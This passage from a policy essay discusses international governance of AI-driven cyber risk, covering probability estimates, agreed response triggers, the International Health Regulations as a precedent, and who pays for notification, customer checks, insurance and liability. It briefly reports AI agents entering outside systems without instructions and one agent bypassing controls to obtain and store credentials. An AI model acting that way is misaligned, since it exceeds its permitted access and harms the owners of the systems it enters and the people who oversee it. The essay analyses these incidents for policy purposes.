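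Contributors will also want to know who can see what they share. Mengesha suggests, for a related scheme, that the risk scenarios could be shared widely, and each organisation's response plans only with those who need them. In a joint assessment, the public could see the findings, ranges and dissents, participating governments could see each country's data, and only the people fixing an unpatched flaw would get its technical details. Each restriction makes the assessment harder to check, and the countries with the least to contribute are likely to see the least. Releasing restricted material after a fixed period would reduce both problems.

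### Three estimates and one decision

Suppose national bodies in countries C, D and E estimate the chance that the hospital event defined above will happen in their own country in the next year at 10, 30 and 60 per cent respectively. They agree that the event would cost 100 units of money and that good offline backups, at 5 units per country, would prevent it completely. A country should pay for a measure if the chance of the event multiplied by the loss is greater than the measure's cost. The break-even chance is therefore 5 per cent for backups and 40 per cent for a measure that costs 40 units, such as rebuilding hospital networks.

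| Country | Estimated chance | Expected loss | Net gain from the measure costing 5 | Net gain from the measure costing 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10% | 10 | 5 | −30 |
| D | 30% | 30 | 25 | −10 |
| E | 60% | 60 | 55 | 20 |

All three should want the backups even if they disagree about the likelihood, so they can act now without settling that disagreement. Only E would pay for the new networks.

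A report that gave only the average estimate, about 33 per cent, would hide this. A reader who relied on it would reject the expensive measure everywhere, including in E, whose experts think it worth the money. A report that gave the estimates in words would hide more, because C and D could both call the event "unlikely" on the climate panel's scale even though only one of them would adopt a measure costing 20.

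The agreement on backups depends on the other figures. If backups worked only half the time, the break-even chance would double to 10 per cent, and C would have nothing to gain. If C believed that backups worked but put the loss at 40 instead of 100, its break-even chance would be 12.5 per cent and it would refuse. The three countries can therefore disagree about the likelihood and still agree on a measure only if their estimates of how well it works and how large the loss would be are fairly close. That is a good reason to spend as much effort on testing defences as on estimating the danger.

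The example also assumes that each country can protect itself whatever the others do. If its protection depends on a neighbour, as in the two-state model, E may have reason to help pay for the neighbour's defences. Suppose E is safe only if D also rebuilds its networks, which would cost D 10 more than it is worth to D. E could pay that 10, bringing its own total to 50, and still avoid an expected loss of 60. If E's safety also depended on C, E would have to pay another 30, and its total of 80 would exceed the expected loss.

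Prevention makes it harder to find out later whose estimate was right. If the chance stayed the same and nobody did anything, four years without the event would be a strong sign that E's body had been too pessimistic, since the chance of that is below 3 per cent by its estimate and 66 per cent by C's. Once all three have good backups, the event will not happen whichever estimate was right, so the bodies would have to judge their estimates by near misses, such as intrusions that reached a hospital's systems but did not stop its work.

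*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes a similar way of reaching agreement in law. People who disagree about fundamental principles can still agree on the result of a case and on a narrow explanation for it. When they get stuck on an abstract question, they turn to a more particular one. A Chinese official worried about American spies, a British official worried about ransomware and a Ghanaian official worried about fraud could likewise all support offline backups for hospitals.

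Such an agreement covers only the case at hand. The dispute about likelihood matters again for the measure costing 40, and it would matter for backups if their price rose a lot. A government can also put off a decision, whereas a court must decide the case before it.

### Deciding in advance what a warning will lead to

Governments can make delay harder by agreeing beforehand what they will do when an indicator reaches a certain level. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for this purpose. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for responding to them. Each plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps, such as ten hospitals all planning to call the same small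 emergency team. As in the three-country example, organisations that cannot agree on probabilities can still tell one another how they would respond, Mengesha argues.

A joint assessment could include triggers like these, with the levels here only as illustrations:

| What happens | Agreed level | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent enters an outside system without instructions | One case | The developer notifies the victim and both governments within 72 hours |
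| A company announces an open-weight model | It appears to match a closed model that its developer had restricted | Two countries' institutes test it together within two weeks |
| Attackers turn patches into exploits | In under a day, for widely used software | Hospitals and power companies patch within two days, with outside help if they need it |

The wording of a trigger can affect how early governments act. If they had tied a patching effort to the UK institute's finding on Kimi K3.1 Pro, they would have started after anyone could download the model. A trigger tied to the model's release in October would have given them a head start, but they would have acted on weaker evidence.

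Nobody knows the natural threshold, so agreeing on a level that triggers action also gives governments a threshold they all know. Mengesha cites the climate experiments as a warning about unknown thresholds. An agreed trigger only partly solves this problem, because it settles when to act but not how much action is enough. The United States and China agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents, but there is still not even a published level for sending an alert.

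Organisations have reasons to resist written triggers. According to Mengesha, vagueness preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and a fixed rule limits their managers' freedom. Trigger levels are also hard to set. If a trigger is too sensitive, people start to ignore its false alarms, and if it is not sensitive enough, harm builds up unnoticed. Some triggers can even loosen safeguards. Mengesha notes a provision under which Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. If two competitors had such a provision, a lapse by one could allow the other to lower its safeguards.

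To make companies keep their word, Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A company could also put up a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. This could work for companies under one government's law. Governments are unlikely to put up bonds against themselves, so their main penalty would be having to explain publicly why they had not acted.

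Many countries would also struggle to act on a warning. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference studied, about two-thirds had reasonably stable arrangements for spotting and monitoring signs of risk, but only around 40 per cent had them for emergency response and recovery. Fewer than 30 per cent had them for sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders.

### The precedent of the International Health Regulations

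The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every state, require a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing that an event on its territory may be an international emergency. Officials ask whether the event's impact on health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Two clear yes answers are enough, so officials can report before they know the cause or the final toll. A similar test would have caught the Medicare intrusion early, whatever the damage turned out to be, because the intrusion was unexpected and crossed a border.

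The duty is this broad because a narrower one failed. Until a revision in 2005, governments had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. People in southern China began falling ill with SARS in November 2002, but the Chinese government did not report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003. The disease then spread to more than two dozen countries.

Some governments report late because they do not know what is happening. Ebola was killing people in Guinea from December 2013, but laboratories did not identify it until March 2014. Other governments report late because they fear the consequences. When South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, dozens of countries banned flights from southern Africa, which gave health ministries a reason to report more slowly next time. The 24-hour deadline also starts only once officials have assessed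 the event, so a government that is slow to assess it does not break the rule.

The 2005 revision therefore allowed WHO to follow up reports from other sources. On 31 December 2019 its staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health commission's website. WHO asked China for details on 1 January and received them on 3 January, although the regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. An international body with the same power over AI incidents could have questioned OpenAI after Hugging Face's disclosure in July, without waiting for a government to report the incident.

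After the pandemic, governments changed the regulations again. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows the amendments word for word. Officials who have too little information to complete an assessment were previously allowed to consult WHO, and now they "should". If a government turns down WHO's offer of help and the risk is serious enough, WHO now "should" tell other countries what it knows, a change from "may". The amendments also add a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency. As before, WHO's director-general can go on to declare an emergency if the affected government still disagrees after 48 hours of talks. In return, WHO generally keeps a government's report confidential until there is an emergency to declare.

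The amendments did little to protect countries from travel bans when they report promptly, and the regulations still contain no penalties for late reporting. *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), published by the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, welcomes a new mechanism to coordinate funding but finds no concrete obligation on rich countries to provide money, technology or timely access to health products. Eleven states rejected the amendments, most of them because their parliaments had to approve the changes first. The United States rejected them over sovereignty.

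Copying this system for AI would be difficult. WHO has staff in many countries and decades of practice, and no comparable body exists for AI incidents. A health ministry usually hears of an outbreak from its own hospitals, but Australia heard about the Medicare intrusion from OpenAI, so a duty to report would have to begin with companies. Governments all want to prevent epidemics, but many want to keep their hackers' methods secret. The most useful lesson may be that fear of travel bans discourages countries from reporting outbreaks. Governments could encourage prompt reports of accidental intrusions by agreeing not to treat them as admissions of attack.

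### Who pays for each preventive measure

Some measures are worth a state's money even if no other state adopts them. Others mostly benefit foreigners, so a state will want something in return for paying for them.

| Measure | Who pays first | Own interest or reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | The company whose system caused or suffered the incident | Own interest for victims at home, reciprocity for victims abroad |
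| Help for poorly defended states | Richer states and companies | Own interest where networks are connected, otherwise generosity or influence |
| Strong models for defenders | Developers, or governments that subsidise access | Own interest at home, trust or alliance abroad |
| Customer checks | Cloud providers and AI developers, then their customers | Mostly reciprocity |
| Procurement rules | Taxpayers and software makers | Own interest |
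| Insurance | Policyholders | Own interest |
| Liability | The company at fault | Own interest for victims at home, reciprocity for victims abroad |

Microsoft's December framework proposes compulsory notification. According to *Microsoft's AI safety framework treats AI agents as insider risks* (Zorz, 2026), a company that deploys another company's model would generally have to notify the government within 72 hours of confirming a critical incident. OpenAI had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August. If the same deadline had applied to it from that date, it would have had to give notice by 15 August, almost four weeks before it wrote to Australia. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because it starts only once an incident is confirmed. The health regulations tolerate a slow assessment for the same reason.

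The proposed reporting duty is also narrow. It covers only stolen model weights, containment failures that affect national security, and safeguard failures that cause significant harm to others. Since the Medicare data was apparently not very sensitive, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. Microsoft has its own reason to prefer a high threshold, because an incident it acknowledges would probably fall below it too: one of its agents bypassed controls to obtain credentials and stored them where it should not have. For near misses and warning signs, Microsoft wants a separate system that legally protects those who share information. It also wants a single place to send reports, which would save every company work and give a joint assessment a more accurate count.

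Helping poorly defended states can save the donor money. In the earlier two-state example, a secure state with an unsecured neighbour faced a yearly cost of 42 million dollars. If the neighbour could not afford protection, the secure state could pay for both states' protection, 34 million in all, and save 8 million. The World Internet Conference warns that donated tools are of lasting use only if people in the receiving country can maintain them. It wants donors to judge their programmes by whether anyone uses and updates the tools.

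Companies have begun to provide some of this help. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September 2026, commits 1 billion dollars to subsidised models, training, technical support and partnerships for essential services in the United States and abroad. A town's water company may badly need this support. But part of the commitment is in OpenAI's own products, and a water company that builds its defences around them will probably keep buying them when the subsidy ends.

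AI developers disagree about how widely to share their strongest models with defenders. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that OpenAI argued in an April plan for giving vetted users, including local governments and smaller infrastructure companies, several levels of access instead of limiting access to a short list of approved organisations. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* contrasts this with Anthropic's tighter restrictions. Each company's position suits the product it was offering at the time, although each also has a serious safety argument.

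Access abroad tends to follow alliances. OpenAI addressed its April plan to the United States and its allies. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, from November, reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, enough for 3,000 full-length attempts at one of the UK institute's cyber ranges. Allies can treat access as part of a wider exchange of favours. Countries outside the alliances have less to offer in return, and they often need the most help with patching. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) calls the present a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can use advanced AI before attackers widely have it. The time pressure is real because open-weight models lag only briefly behind the most advanced ones, but OpenAI can also use it to sell its products.

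Customer checks require providers to find out who is using their services, as banks do. Microsoft wants them at several points, including for anyone who rents very large amounts of computing power or gets special access to dangerous capabilities. Providers would identify the person who ultimately controls an account, which could expose the resellers who open accounts under false details. Checks by cloud companies could also reach people who run open-weight models on rented machines, whose activity the model's developer can't see. They would not reach people who run the models on their own machines.

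One careless provider is enough to make the checks ineffective, so a country that imposes them alone loses business and gains little safety. Microsoft therefore proposes a common minimum standard. Governments have some experience with this approach from fighting money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989, lists countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere treat business from those countries with more suspicion. As one of the largest cloud providers, Microsoft would have to do many of these checks itself, but smaller competitors would find the fixed costs harder to bear.

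Governments can use procurement to speed up fixes without an international agreement. A government can refuse to buy software from a company that fixes flaws too slowly, and if the company speeds up, its other customers benefit too. Microsoft suggests contracts with patch deadlines that depend on how easily attackers could exploit a flaw, along with automatic updates. The deadlines would sometimes have to be very short. Zorz reports that a researcher with an OpenAI agent found a critical flaw in OpenJDK, a widely used version of the Java programming platform, in about an hour, and had a working exploit roughly two hours later, for less than 200 dollars.

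Microsoft concedes that hurried patches have led to outages. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airports. A sensible contract would require testing as well as speed. Microsoft is also a major supplier of software to governments, so it would be helping to write the terms on which they buy its products.

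Insurers can charge less to customers who patch quickly or keep good backups, which rewards prevention without a new law. Some interest is already visible, since Zurich Insurance and the insurance broker Marsh signed OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, alongside dozens of companies that sell security products. Insurance works best when losses are frequent and separate, but one flaw in common software can hit thousands of policyholders in the same week. Insurers therefore protect themselves against the worst cases. In 2022 Lloyd's of London told insurers in its market to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from their cyber policies. Whether a hospital gets paid may then depend on whether the attack is attributed to a state, which governments often dispute.

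Liability rules make the party that could have prevented a harm pay for it. In *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, Giella (2026) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, as wanting to prevent AI risks from "being externalized", or passed on to other people. Liability is the most direct way to do that, but the five steps in Giella's summary of Microsoft's framework don't include a liability rule.

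A government can easily make companies liable to victims at home. It has less reason to let foreign hospitals collect damages from its companies unless its own hospitals can do the same abroad. States accepted such a bargain for space. Under a 1972 convention, a country must pay for damage on the ground caused by any object launched from its territory, even by a private company. The Soviet Union paid Canada 3 million Canadian dollars after a nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris there in 1978. This liability gives governments a reason to license private launches, and the United States also requires launch companies to carry insurance. A similar rule for AI agents would give a developer's home government a reason to check that research software cannot reach the internet unsupervised. But damage by an AI agent can be harder to trace than satellite debris. Hugging Face did not know whose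 agent had broken in until OpenAI came forward.
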